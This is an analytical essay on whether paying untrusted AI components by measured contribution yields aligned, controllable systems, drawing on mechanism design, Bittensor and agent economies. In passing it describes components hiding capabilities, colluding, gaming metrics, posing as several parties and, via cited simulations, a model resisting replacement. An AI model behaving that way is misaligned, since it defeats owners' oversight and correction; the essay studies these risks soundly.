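# Can paying untrusted components by measured contribution produce a controllable AI system?

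## The question and the argument behind it

In a composite AI system, several separately supplied parts jointly produce the output. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a financial report that none of the agents involved could produce alone. One agent takes the order and passes the search for news and company filings to a second. A third extracts the revenue and income figures from the filings, a fourth runs the trend analysis in code, and the first writes up the result.

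A component is a paid part of the system together with whoever operates it. The part may be a model, an agent, a program, or a machine that trains or runs one. The owner, whom economists call the "principal", is the person or body whose aims the whole system should serve. Components are untrusted when the owner cannot take their aims, abilities or honesty for granted, as happens when they come from different firms or from strangers on the internet.

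An owner who doesn't trust a system's components can open up each one and test it until there are grounds for confidence, or can leave its insides alone, measure what it adds to the whole, and pay it accordingly. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, the economists Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) point out that an auctioneer can raise revenue without any good account of how human brains produce choices, and they propose to treat AI agents in the same spirit. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies which rules lead self-interested parties to a result somebody wants. Paying components by measured contribution may make the system serve its owner and stay under the owner's control, or it may mostly teach the components to chase the score, pose as several parties and make deals with one another.

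### A retriever, a reasoner and a checker

Suppose an owner sells answers to tax questions and processes the questions in batches. Three suppliers provide the parts. The retriever R finds the relevant documents, the reasoner S writes the answers, and the checker C catches mistakes before the answers go out. A batch is worth the following to the owner, in some unit of money:

| Components at work | Value of a batch |
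|---|---|
| None, or any set without S | 0 |
| S alone | 40 |
| S and C | 50 |
| R and S | 70 |
| R, S and C | 100 |

A component's marginal contribution is the value of the whole with it minus the value without it. For R that is 100 − 50 = 50, for C it is 100 − 70 = 30, and for S it is the full 100, since without S there are no answers. The contributions of R and C depend on each other. Without C, R would add only 30, and without R, C would add only 10. Each adds more when the other is present because a checker with the source documents catches errors that a checker working from memory would miss.

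### What a self-interested component does

A self-interested component takes whichever action leaves it best off after payment and costs. A language model need not want money for this to apply, because the firm behind it does, and the firm picks the model and decides how much computing to spend on each job. Bergemann and colleagues also accept a reading on which an AI system's "preferences" are just shorthand for coherent behavior. If the system's choices are stable enough, an outsider can describe them as if it were maximizing something.

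In their notation, the owner gets a value *v* from an action, while the component gets *u* + *R*, where *u* is what the action is worth to the component without any reward, with costs counted as negative, and *R* (not the retriever) is the reward attached to the action. The owner cannot choose *u* and often does not know it. The owner can choose *R*, and hopes to set it so that the action with the highest *u* + *R* also has the highest *v*. For some of their results, Bergemann and colleagues treat rewards as free and unlimited, which makes sense when a reward is a number in a training run. But a supplier wants cash, so every increase in *R* costs the owner money.

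Suppose proper checking costs C's supplier 5 per batch in computing, and the owner pays C a flat fee of 10. The supplier keeps 5 if C checks properly and 10 if C approves everything without checking. Approving everything is best for the supplier whatever R and S do, which makes it the supplier's dominant strategy.

Now the owner drops the fee and gives each of the three a fifth of the batch's value. Suppose honest work costs R and C 5 each and S 10. If all three work, the batch is worth 100 and each receives 20, which leaves C with 15 after its cost. If C stopped checking, it would save the 5, but the batch would be worth only 70 and C would get 14. R and S would lose more by stopping. All three working is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that none of them can gain by changing its action alone.

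It is also an equilibrium for every component to stay idle. If S alone started working, it would receive a fifth of 40, or 8, which is less than its cost of 10, and R or C working alone would earn nothing. So a payment rule can have both a good equilibrium and a bad one, and proving that the good one exists does not show that the components will reach it. Theorists prize dominant strategies because they avoid this problem.

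A payment rule is incentive compatible if honest, useful work is each component's best choice. Bergemann and colleagues split this into honesty (the component reports truthfully what it is and can do) and obedience (it then does what the designer asks). The rule has to deter both failures at once, since a component can misreport its abilities and then ignore its instructions.

This is hard only because the owner cannot see everything. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) uses two standard categories from microeconomics to describe what the owner cannot see. Hidden action, or moral hazard, concerns what a component does after the owner has engaged it, such as whether C actually checked the answers. Hidden information, or adverse selection, concerns what a component knows about itself beforehand, such as that R's index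 of tax documents is two years out of date. The agency loss is the gap between the result the owner intended and the result the owner gets.

Their worked example of hidden action is set in a gold mine. The employer cannot watch the miner, but can see whether the find is good (worth $2,000) or poor ($500). Hard work raises the chance of a good find from one third to two thirds. Under a fixed wage the miner shirks, so the employer pays nothing and expects $1,000. A bonus of $100 for a good find makes hard work worthwhile for the miner, and the employer's expected profit rises to about $1,433. The example shows much of the appeal of paying for results, since the employer never has to observe effort. It also shows a good part of what the approach takes for granted, because everyone in it can tell a good find from a poor one.

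Hidden information needs different tools. In Bergemann and colleagues' model, capabilities "can be concealed but not counterfeited". This asymmetry matters for AI because a test will expose a retriever that claims skill it lacks, but may well miss one that deliberately performs below its ability. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) lists what else a self-interested agent may do if nobody manages its incentives: avoid hard tasks, exaggerate its confidence to get picked, send needless messages to look useful, withhold information, or join a group that profits at the system's expense.

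### Aligned and controllable

A composite system is aligned if its overall behavior serves its owner's aims. It is controllable if the owner can inspect, redirect, stop and correct it. A system can have either property without the other, although people often use the two words almost interchangeably.

Suppose R, S and C work under a contract written in code that pays out automatically and that nobody can amend. They consistently deliver accurate answers, and the owner is satisfied. If the owner then decides to stop serving one group of customers, they have no way to make the system stop, so the system was never controllable even though it was aligned.

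In the reverse case, the owner has every means of control and can read all the logs, replace C overnight and halt the whole system. But the owner pays by customer ratings, and S's supplier has noticed that customers give high ratings to answers that promise them a refund. The system follows every instruction it receives and still gives bad tax advice. Halting it would reduce the value of a batch to 0 and would not produce good answers.

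Tomašev and colleagues also list alignment and interruptibility (a reliable way to shut agents down from outside) as separate requirements. Payment seems better suited to alignment. It can encourage components to serve the owner's aims, but the power to stop a system depends on who has authority over the machines and the rules. Components paid by the batch also lose income whenever the owner stops the system.

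### From agoric systems to Bittensor

The idea goes back at least to 1988, when Mark Miller and Eric Drexler published three papers on what they called agoric systems, after the Greek *agora*, a meeting and market place. In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) imagined programs with different owners and goals trading across a network. The owner of a processor charges programs for time on it. Each program passes its costs on to the programs it serves, and may add a royalty for its author, until the bill reaches a human user. Each program needs very little information about the rest of the system. If it sells its output for more than its inputs cost, it is adding value as measured by demand in the rest of the system, because prices already reflect how much others want those inputs.

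Users pay only for what they think is worth the price, so Miller and Drexler expected consumer choice to make the market serve human purposes, "potentially better than anything programmers could plan or understand". They also thought the system as a whole would typically have no goals. Such a system can still be aligned in the sense used here, because it can serve somebody's aims without having its own. But it has no single place where an owner could correct its goals.

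The evidence came from laboratory auctions in which people who could only bid and accept converged quickly on the prices that economic theory considers optimal. Simple programs had done about as well. *Fundamental market design as a layer of AI-agent alignment* (2026) cites a later result, Gode and Sunder's "zero-intelligence" traders, whose market produced orderly outcomes because of its rules, despite the traders' lack of intelligence. These findings are striking, but they concern trade in simple goods, where no buyer had to work out whether a plausible answer to a tax question was correct.

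Miller and Drexler noticed some of the weak points. They wrote that reputation systems that work by avoiding bad providers fail if new pseudonyms are easy to create. A newcomer can post a bond to guarantee good service, but only if the newcomer and the customer both trust a third party to hold the bond and judge the performance.

Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays for machine learning work, is the largest attempt so far to put something like this into practice. *Incentivizing Intelligence* (Steeves, Shaabana and colleagues, 2022) proposed "that a market system can be used to effectively produce machine intelligence". In this design, models on different computers query one another and score what they get back. The score is meant to be a model's Shapley value, which is the change in prediction error when the model joins, averaged over every order in which the models could join. A shared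 ledger collects the scores and pays out tokens, mostly to models that holders of more than half the stake vouch for. The network launched in November 2021 and had 4,096 participants when the paper appeared. Unlike in the agoric picture, where the user who pays also judges the work, Bittensor pays in newly created tokens and uses other participants' scores to decide who receives them. The system therefore depends heavily on the people and programs that do the scoring.

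Bittensor's *The network* describes the current system as a set of subnets, each a separate market for one kind of work, such as running language models or storing data. Whoever registers a subnet becomes its owner and writes the rules for the work and for scoring it. Miners do the work, and validators score the miners. To become a validator, a participant needs enough stake, meaning tokens that it or its backers lock up to give it weight in decisions. A procedure named Yuma Consensus combines the validators' scores, weighted by stake, to set each miner's pay. The pay comes from emission, the steady creation of new tokens. According to Bittensor's *Emissions*, the network has created 0.5 TAO, its main currency, every 12 seconds since December 2025. By default, 18% of a subnet's emission to participants goes to the subnet owner, 41% to miners and 41% to validators and their backers, though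 subnet owners can now change that split within limits. Token holders direct more emission to the subnets they favor by buying into them. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (Maymin, 2026) counted 128 active subnets in March 2026, with up to 256 participants each, sharing about $1.2 million a day. Maymin co-owns a project on the network.

Token holders and validators hold much of the power over who earns what in a subnet, so a subnet owner is not automatically an owner in the sense of this argument. Each subnet has its own scoring rule, and the protocol does not require scores to measure marginal contribution.

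Whether pay follows good work is then a question for data. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, analyzed 6.7 million daily records from the 64 subnets active up to February 2025. Miners' rewards correlated at roughly 0.5 to 0.8 with their stake, and at only 0.1 to 0.3 with their performance. I would be wrong to read this as a measure of true quality, 

since the performance figure is itself a score that validators hand out. Some of the link with stake may also run backwards: in the 2022 design the protocol adds a participant's earnings to its stake. And the network changed how it divides emission among subnets the day after the data end. Even so, designers can evidently set out to pay for contribution and end up paying largely for wealth.

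### Seven premises

The case for "yes" is rarely set out in full. Written as an argument, it needs seven premises.

1. A payment rule exists that makes useful work each component's best choice. The flat fee for C fails this test. Theory does offer a rule that pays agents by marginal contribution and makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy, but only under idealized conditions. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* treats it as an open question whether anything similar holds for language-model agents whose contributions are noisy estimates.

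2. Somebody can measure each component's contribution. To learn that R adds 50, the owner has to know that a batch without R would have been worth 50, and on an ordinary day nobody runs that batch.

3. Evaluators, the parties that score components, report honestly. If the owner cannot judge tax answers and hires someone who can, that person's report is one more thing the owner has to take on trust or pay for.

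4. The measure tracks what the owner wants. Customer ratings did not, in the case of the promised refunds. Raising the score without raising the value it stands for is metric gaming, and it can happen with perfectly honest evaluators.

5. Each payee is one party. R's supplier might register five retrievers that share one index and collect five payments, which is a Sybil attack.

6. Payees act independently. An equilibrium rules out gains from changing course alone. It does not rule out gains for S and C together, if C agrees to pass whatever S writes and S's supplier shares the proceeds.

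7. The owner keeps the power to change the rules and stop the system.

If the first six hold and the components respond to money, each component does best by doing work the owner values, and the system as a whole is aligned. Concluding that the system is also controllable requires the power to change its rules and stop it. The qualification about money matters because a supplier paid by a competitor to ruin the owner's tax service has a large *u* of its own, and the owner may be unable to afford an *R* that outweighs it.

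If a premise is false, this argument fails, but that doesn't show that composite systems must go wrong, because an owner has tools other than payment. Current advocates of markets for AI agents mostly rely on those tools too. Tomašev and colleagues call markets "a natural mechanism for establishing incentives" that can help align groups of agents, but they add safeguards: identities tied to legal owners, monitoring for collusion, deposits that misbehaving agents forfeit, and circuit breakers that halt activity. They also want every agent to meet standards of alignment and robustness before it may enter the market. Their proposal is more cautious than the one the seven premises describe, and it relies much less on payment because the components are already partly trusted before they are paid.

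## What payment rules can and cannot guarantee

Vickrey (1961), in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, proposed that the winner of a sealed-bid auction should pay the second-highest bid or, where the bidders are sellers, receive the second-lowest. This rule makes honesty a bidder's best policy. Payment by marginal contribution grew out of this proposal. The first premise of the argument, that some payment rule makes useful work each component's best choice, relies heavily on it.

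### The second-price auction

Suppose the owner of the tax service needs one checker and three suppliers each offer one. Proper checking costs them 5, 8 and 12 per batch, and each knows only its own cost. They submit sealed bids. The owner hires the lowest bidder and pays it the second-lowest bid. If all three bid their true costs, the supplier with a cost of 5 wins, receives 8 and makes a profit of 3.

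That supplier could not have earned more with any other bid. Any bid below 8 wins and earns the same 8, because the winner's own bid never sets the price, and any bid above 8 loses the job and the profit of 3. The supplier with a cost of 8 could win by bidding under 5, but it would then receive 5 for work that costs it 8. This holds whether or not the rivals bid honestly, so bidding one's true cost is a dominant strategy. If the owner instead paid winners their own bid, the cheapest supplier would have to guess how far above 5 it could bid, and if it guessed too high, the job would go to a supplier that does the same work at higher cost.

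The winner's profit of 3 is also exactly what its presence saves, since without it the cheapest checker would cost 8 instead of 5.

### Paying each component what it adds

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, or VCG, extends this to components that work together. It has three steps.

1. Every component reports its cost.
2. The owner selects the set of components whose joint value, less their reported costs, is highest.
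3. For each selected component, the owner adds up what everybody else (the owner included) gets from this arrangement, subtracts the most they could get without that component, and pays it the difference.

If R, S and C have zero costs, the owner selects all three and pays each its marginal contribution: 50 to R, 100 to S and 30 to C.

R's report affects whether R is hired, but not how much R is paid if hired. If R reports a cost of *c*, the owner compares 100 − *c* with the 50 available without R, hires R if *c* is below 50, and pays 50. In effect, R's report accepts or rejects a fixed offer of 50, though reports from S and C can change that offer. If R's true cost were 20, reporting 40 would change nothing, and reporting 60 would lose R a job that brings a profit of 30. If its true cost were 60, reporting 40 would win R a job at a loss. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy here too.

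Under VCG, a component's profit equals the net value of the whole system minus an amount the component cannot influence. The component therefore gains from anything that raises the system's net value and loses from anything that lowers it, as an owner would.

The rule also encourages effort, provided the owner pays according to the batch's actual value. If C idles, the batch is worth 70, so C has added nothing and receives nothing. This payment rule removes the equilibrium in which every component idles. With the earlier costs of 5 for R, 10 for S and 5 for C, S adds at least 40 whatever the others do, so its supplier always does best by working. Once S works, R adds at least 30 and C at least 10, so their suppliers also gain by working.

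However, with zero costs the payments total 180 for a batch worth 100, so the owner loses 80 each time. (With the earlier costs they total 170.) The rule overpays because R, S and C are complements, so it credits the same value to several of them. For example, the extra accuracy from a checker with source documents disappears if either the checker or the documents are removed, so the rule credits it in full to both C and R.

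An owner can recover some of this by charging entry fees, as long as no component's fee depends on its own report. Fees of 30 for R, 80 for S and 20 for C would cut the bill from 180 to 50 without giving any component a reason to misreport. But R would then net only 20, and if its true cost were 25, its supplier would stay away even though R adds 50. An owner who knew the costs could set fees that keep every supplier in, but would then not need an elaborate payment rule to discover those costs.

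### Why there is no cheaper version

A 1977 result by Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont largely rules out a better rule. As stated by Novikov (2026) in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, when the range of possible preferences is rich enough, every rule that is efficient (always selects the most valuable arrangement) and makes honesty a dominant strategy belongs to the Groves family. This family consists of VCG with different fees, and in general its payments do not balance. Dividing the 100 by Shapley value, for instance, would balance the payments, but honesty would no longer be a dominant strategy.

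Efficiency is the easiest of the theorem's conditions for an owner to give up. Suppose the owner posts prices of 15 for R, 20 for S and 15 for C. Each supplier accepts if its cost is below the price and has no reason to misreport anything, and the owner pays at most 50. The owner loses the occasional good trade, such as a retriever that costs 16 to run, but most real buyers would accept that.

A weaker requirement than dominant strategies is Bayesian incentive compatibility, which means that honesty is each party's best choice on average, given its beliefs about the others and given that they are honest too. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found efficient rules that meet this requirement without a subsidy, but some participants may expect to lose by taking part. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, later proved that such rules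 cannot always avoid this problem. They considered one seller and one buyer trading one object. Each knows its own value for the object and sees the other's as a random draw from an interval in which every value is possible. If the two intervals overlap, no rule can be Bayesian incentive compatible, efficient and free of subsidy while ensuring that neither party expects to lose by taking part.

Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The smallest subsidy that makes an efficient rule possible is then 1/6 on average, which equals the entire expected gain from trade. On the paper's figures, the best unsubsidized rule still captures 27/32 of that gain, about 84%, by letting the trade go ahead only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. A simple game achieves the same result. Buyer and seller each name a price, and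 they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. Although the buyer bids low and the seller asks high, no voluntary, unsubsidized rule can do better.

The overlap condition matters just as much. If the owner knows that checking is worth 30 and that no supplier's costs exceed 12, a fixed price of 12 is honest, efficient and voluntary, so the impossibility result does not apply. Myerson and Satterthwaite also give an exception in which the intervals overlap but only a few values can occur. The seller's value is 1 or 4, the buyer's is 0 or 3, and "sell at 2 if both are willing" meets all three requirements. The theorem therefore matters most when a component's cost is close to what its work is worth and neither side can estimate the other's figure precisely, and it matters little for a component that costs almost nothing to run.

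Outside money would also solve the problem. Bittensor gets some by creating new tokens, although existing holders bear the cost because their share of the supply shrinks.

### Teams that share what they produce

VCG and the trading theorem are mostly about hidden information. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) studies hidden action in a group, where everyone can see the joint output but not who worked. Its result applies to a team that divides exactly what it produces among its members.

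Suppose R, S and C form such a team, with equal shares and no owner, and C chooses how many answers to check. The team gains from buying another unit of computing as long as it raises the value of the batch by more than 1. But C's supplier keeps only a third of the increase, so it stops buying once the next unit adds less than 3.

Unequal shares don't help, and neither do bonuses at particular levels of output. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives a full proof. At the efficient level of effort, a member who slacks off enough to save 1 in effort costs reduces the team's output by about 1. To deter this, the member's pay must drop by at least 1. But no one can tell who slacked, so the pay of all three members must drop by that much, or at least 3 in total. A team that always pays out exactly what it makes cannot do this, because its total pay drops by only about 1.

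The proof requires effort that can vary smoothly. When suppliers can only work or idle, as in the original tax example, equal thirds are enough to keep them working. C's supplier would save 5 by idling but lose 10, a third of 30. The proof also requires that the team always receives the whole output. Border shows how easily the result changes without this condition. The owner could promise R 10, S 15 and C 10 if the batch is worth the full 100, and nothing otherwise. Working costs them 5, 10 and 5, so each supplier loses by slacking while the others work. If all three work, the owner keeps 65.

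Holmstrom concluded that the principal's role is therefore to run payment schemes that do not balance. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* points out that shareholders can fill this role without monitoring anybody, by claiming whatever the team does not receive. A composite system has an owner who can do the same, so it is better placed than a leaderless cooperative of components.

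All-or-nothing pay is crude, though. Everyone idling is an equilibrium again, one unlucky batch leaves three honest suppliers unpaid, and the owner prefers a batch worth 99, for which they owe nothing, to one worth 100. Novikov summarizes two later results that suggest gentler schemes.

Eyal Winter asked how to pay a team so that working is the only equilibrium. His answer is to pay members unequally. One member gets a large enough share to make working worthwhile even alone, the next gets enough to make it worthwhile if the first works, and so on. In the tax example, shares of 26% for S and 17% each for R and C are enough. S gets 10.4 for working alone, against a cost of 10. If S works, R gains at least 5.1 by working, against a cost of 5, and the same is true of C if both S and R work. The shares total 60%, the same as three equal shares of 20%, but now it is no longer an equilibrium for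 everyone to idle. The owner does need to know the costs and the value table rather precisely.

Gabriel Carroll's 2015 theorem applies when the owner knows much less, being aware of some of the methods a supplier could use but not necessarily all of them. If the supplier cares only about expected profit and cannot be made to pay the owner, the contract with the best guaranteed result gives the supplier a fixed share of output. Suppose the owner knows the supplier can produce work worth 100 on average at a cost of 25, and offers half. The supplier can expect a profit of 50 − 25 = 25, so it will switch to a method unknown to the owner only if that also earns it at least 25. The output must then be worth at least 50, which leaves the owner at least 25. No other contract guarantees the owner more. This is probably the most useful of these theorems for untrusted components, because it shows that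 a simple rule gives the best guarantee when the owner doesn't know everything a component can do. But the guarantee holds only if measured output reflects real value, since a method that inflates the measurement and produces nothing would satisfy the supplier just as well.

Payment rules that reward useful work exist when suppliers want money and the owner can see the value of their output. To use these rules, the owner has to give up some good trades, some willing participants or much of the profit, but can choose which.

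### Components that report and then act

Unlike a bidder, an AI component acts after it reports. Bergemann and colleagues build their 2026 framework around this difference. A component's private "type" consists of the actions it can take, its preferences, its beliefs about the world and the quality of the information it will receive. It makes a report, receives an instruction, learns more about the task, and then acts. A "report" here includes test scores, interviews, a track record in a trial period, and anything else the owner considers before setting the terms.

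Misreporting and then disobeying is called a double deviation. An invented case shows why deterring each separately is not enough. Some reasoning models can only write answers, while others can also file forms with the tax office. The owner pays 20 for a model that can file, with a penalty of 30 for any filing the customer did not request. The owner pays 12 for a model that can only write, with no penalty because none seems necessary. One model, S, can file, and an outside company would pay its supplier 15 for unrequested filings.

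| What S's supplier gets | S obeys | S disobeys |
|---|---|---|
| S reveals that it can file | 20 | 20 + 15 − 30 = 5 |
| S hides that it can file | 12 | 12 + 15 = 27 |

A model loses money if it only lies or only disobeys, but if it does both, it earns more than it would by working honestly. The owner can fix this at no cost by adding the penalty to both contracts, because a model that truly cannot file will never incur it. Lying and disobeying together then yields −3. In the formal version, the owner attaches a prohibitive penalty to every action that the reported type should not take.

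Since no component can fake an ability, the owner has fewer lies to deter. Bergemann and colleagues work out exactly which behavior an owner can then obtain. Roughly, one considers every closed loop of types in which each can impersonate the next, and adds up what they would gain by doing so. If any loop shows a net gain, no schedule of rewards can produce the behavior, since a reward that deters one lie makes another more tempting. If there is no such loop, either among reports or among the actions that follow a report, suitable rewards exist. A computer can check this efficiently for a fixed plan and a finite list of types, but finding the best plan is much harder.

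Rewards can also depend only on what the evaluator can observe. If it can see neither the action nor the circumstances that made the action right or wrong, Bergemann and colleagues call the exercise "futile". If it sees both exactly, the owner can set a reward for every combination of action and circumstances and get the ideal result. Most components of interest fall between these two cases. In the invented case, the outcome depends on whether the owner notices an unrequested filing.

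Their framework also assumes that the owner announces the rule and sticks to it. If R honestly reports a cost of zero in January and collects its 50, an owner who is free to rewrite the rule may offer 1 in February. R's supplier can foresee this, so it has a reason to exaggerate R's cost from the start. Bergemann and colleagues leave for future work the case where owners revise the rules as they learn. The first premise, which requires a binding rule, is in some tension with the seventh, which requires an owner with the power to change it. A contract could probably ease this tension by fixing how pay works for a set period while leaving the owner free to stop the work.

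### Using components to discipline one another

When the owner cannot see the circumstances directly, it may be able to use another component's report instead. Bergemann and colleagues prove a strong version of this, in which an owner can implement any behavior the components are physically capable of if each component's possible types hold different beliefs about the other components.

Their numerical example can be restated as two checkers reviewing the same tax answer. Half of all answers are correct, and neither checker finds a mistake in those. When an answer is wrong, exactly one checker, chosen at random, finds the mistake. The owner wants both to approve correct answers and both to reject wrong ones, but each checker would rather approve everything. A checker that has found a mistake knows the other has found nothing, while one that has found nothing puts the chance that the other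 has also found nothing at 2/3.

The owner scores each report by how well the beliefs it implies predict the other checker's report. Reporting "clean" earns 7/9 if the other checker reports "clean" and 1/9 otherwise. Reporting "mistake" earns 1 if the other reports "clean" and −1 otherwise. If the other checker is honest, a checker that has found nothing expects 5/9 for telling the truth and 1/3 for lying, while one that has found a mistake gets 1 for telling the truth and 7/9 for lying. A further payment cancels out each checker's private benefit from approving, and an unlimited penalty stops them from taking any action other than the one the reports call for.

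No contract with a supplier can include unlimited penalties, and the scores can also become impractically large. Suppose one type of checker expects another checker to report "clean" with probability 0.60, and a second type expects it with probability 0.61. The formula in the proof multiplies the scores by 5,000 to ensure that they deter a lie worth 1. A checker's pay would then vary by 2,000 depending on what the other checker reports. The owner must also know in advance what each type believes.

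The payment rules guarantee that honest behavior is an equilibrium, but not that it is the only one. The small example has another, in which one checker always reports a mistake and the other never does. Both ignore what they have seen, and every answer is rejected, yet under the scores above neither checker gains by changing its own reports. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and expect later work to look for rules that exclude such outcomes, including collusion.

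Their other multi-component result has a unique equilibrium, but the owner must know how the components' biases are related. Two components each choose a number, and the owner wants both numbers to match the truth. Each component has a private bias. The owner does not know the biases but knows the curve that links them, along which a larger upward bias in one component means a larger downward bias in the other. For example, suppose two reasoners estimate a refund whose correct amount is 500, with biases of +10 and −10, and the owner knows only that the biases are equal and opposite. Left alone, the reasoners answer 510 and 490.

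The owner ties both rewards to the gap between the two answers. The owner chooses a reward schedule with a scale factor such that, in equilibrium, the gap equals that factor times the difference between the biases. The gap therefore reveals the biases, and the slope of the schedule at that gap cancels them. With a factor of 0.1, the answers are 501 and 499, and with 0.01 they are 500.1 and 499.9. The mechanism uses a single simultaneous round.

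The construction is neat but looks fragile. At a factor of 0.01, an accidental error of 0.1 in the gap is indistinguishable from a difference of 10 in the biases, so noisy components would make the correction badly wrong. The method also no longer reaches the ideal result if the two biases can take any values instead of lying on a known curve. How to link rewards in that case is an open problem.

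### Prices from a known objective

Grassi (2026), in *Mechanism-Based Intelligence*, makes the boldest claims for incentives in AI systems. A planner writes the system's objective as a loss, a number to minimize, that depends on every component's action. Backpropagation, the procedure that trains neural networks, computes how much a small change in each action would alter this loss, and that figure becomes the component's price. The component subtracts its private marginal cost from the price and adjusts its action as long as the difference is in its favor.

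Suppose a system needs 10 hours of computing time from two components, and its loss is the square of the shortfall. Supplying *x* and *y* hours costs the components *x*² and 2*y*² respectively. When they supply 4 and 2 hours, the shortfall is 4, and a little more time is worth 8 per hour to the system. The components' marginal costs, 2*x* and 4*y*, are also 8, so neither gains by changing its hours. The sum of the loss and the costs is as low as it can be, even though the planner never learned the costs.

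The transfers behind these prices belong to the Groves family, so they need not balance. If the planner pays each component the amount by which it lowers the loss, the two components receive 48 and 20, a total of 68, while the loss falls by 84. The planner has a surplus of 16 because two sources of computing time partly replace each other. Complements like R, S and C would again produce a deficit.

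Grassi proves that the system has a single equilibrium, which is the best joint outcome. This is a stronger guarantee than VCG gives in general, but it holds only if the planner knows the loss, the actions are real numbers, and the combined loss is smooth and strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with one lowest point). Computing time and bandwidth meet these conditions fairly well. Tax advice doesn't, because the actions are pieces of text and nobody has a differentiable formula for how wrong an answer is. An owner with such a formula would already have solved the hardest part of the problem. Grassi also treats whether the planner's objective reflects human values as out of scope, so "alignment" in the paper means alignment with the objective the planner wrote down.

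### Whether the incentive reaches the model

Every rule so far assumes that a component values the reward and has reasonably stable preferences about everything else. To support this assumption, Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which GPT models' choices often passed standard tests of consistency, and a 2025 finding that larger models choose more consistently between pairs of options. They also expect competition to eliminate incoherent systems, because others could exploit them. But they concede that measured preferences can change with the prompt, and suggest reading their results as conditional on the prompt. This matters especially for a composite system, because components write much of one another's input. R's documents could shift the preferences that the owner assumes are fixed when paying S.

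Training rewards also work differently from money. The theory adds a reward *R* to a fixed preference *u*. Reinforcement learning changes *u* itself, so that the model takes the rewarded actions more often. Once training ends, there may be no *R*, only what the model has learned. Training can also produce behavior that looks strategic even if the model has no strategy. Bergemann and colleagues point out that if developers retrain or remove models whose misconduct they detect, the misconduct that survives is the kind that escapes detection.

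Rauba and colleagues argued in January 2026 that the tools of economics apply to language models, including when one model delegates to another. They say that models can have goals that conflict with their instructions, and that sub-agents hold information the supervising agent lacks. This is because each sub-agent works from its own limited context, its parameters are hard to interpret, and its explanation of an answer may differ from the reasoning that produced it. They therefore recommend monitoring and outcome-based feedback against hidden action, and screening against hidden information.

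The argument about information is convincing because it follows from how people build these systems. The evidence about goals comes largely from simulated scenarios, including some in which a model learned that it was about to be replaced. Even if fully accepted, this evidence shows that a model may resist its instructions, not that it would accept payment to comply. In the formal model, an agent's payoff is the value it places on the outcome plus a transfer. A language model has no use for the transfer unless somebody converts it into training or into a decision about which model to keep running.

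In a composite system, the party that responds to payment is usually the supplier. A firm wants money consistently enough for the theory to apply, but its influence over the model it has chosen is much less certain, so it has its own principal–agent problem with that model. If the model has a habit that neither the supplier nor the system's owner has noticed, a larger payment gives the supplier more reason to look for the habit but does not change it.

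## Economies of programs under a single owner

A supplier that wants money may run a model that doesn't respond to money. This mismatch disappears when one owner builds every component and keeps the accounts. Money is then a number stored next to each program, and no program has to want it. Payment works by selection, because the owner's code copies programs that have accumulated a lot of money and deletes those that have run out.

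Researchers began building such economies in the 1980s to solve the problem of assigning credit. When a reward arrives only at the end of a long chain of actions, it is hard to tell which earlier actions helped to earn it.

### The bucket brigade

John Holland's bucket brigade, from 1985, is named after a line of people passing buckets of water toward a fire. Its components are simple rules, each with a condition and an action. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) describes how the rules bid to post messages on a shared board, where some messages are actions. Each winner pays its bid to the winner of the previous step. Only the last winner collects the outside reward, but a rule that regularly sets up that win receives the last winner's bid, and over many repetitions the money passes back along the chain.

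Suppose the owner of the tax service wrote R, S and C and ran them this way, with a reward of 100 for a correct answer:

| Step | Winner | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | 30 to the house | 55 from S | 25 |
| 2 | S | 55 to R | 85 from C | 30 |
| 3 | C | 85 to S | 100 as reward | 15 |

The house is the owner's own account. The three profits total 70, which with the 30 paid to the house makes 100. The scheme therefore can't run a deficit as VCG did, but it loses VCG's guarantee of honest bidding, because winners pay their own bids and a strategic bidder would bid low.

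If R had found useless documents, the next winner might have bid only 5, and R would have lost 25. If half of R's searches fail like this, R receives 30 on average and just breaks even. A retriever that succeeds more often could bid more than 30, still profit, and replace R. Competition thus pushes each bid toward the job's average value after the bidder has done its part. S's bid measured what R was worth, so nobody had to run a batch without R to find out. But this works only if S can tell good documents from bad ones before it bids.

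In Holland's systems, chains of more than a few rules rarely stayed stable. Eric Baum, a computer scientist, blamed how the systems divided rewards. Many rules were active at once, so a rule could profit from being active when the reward arrived, even if its action had made things worse.

### The Hayek machine and its two rules

Baum's alternative was the Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices bring together knowledge that no central authority could collect. *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (Baum, 1996) proposed an early version, and *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) tested a later one at length.

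Each agent in the later version is a small program with some wealth, and the first agents are random code. Before an auction, every agent simulates its program on the current state of the world and estimates what the resulting state is worth. It bids that estimate or its entire wealth, whichever is lower. The highest bidder pays the previous winner, carries out its actions, and collects any reward plus the next winning bid. An agent with more than ten times the standard starting capital creates a mutated copy of itself, funds the copy from its own wealth, and takes a share of the copy's profits, typically a tenth. All agents pay a tiny tax on the computing they use. The system deletes any agent whose wealth falls below its starting capital.

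These economies depend on two rules. Conservation of money means that whatever one agent pays, another receives. Property rights mean that everything belongs to some agent and all trades are voluntary. Baum and Durdanovic implement property rights by auctioning the whole world to one agent at a time. Only that agent may act on the world, collect its rewards and sell it. The agent can refuse to sell by outbidding everyone else, which costs nothing because it pays itself.

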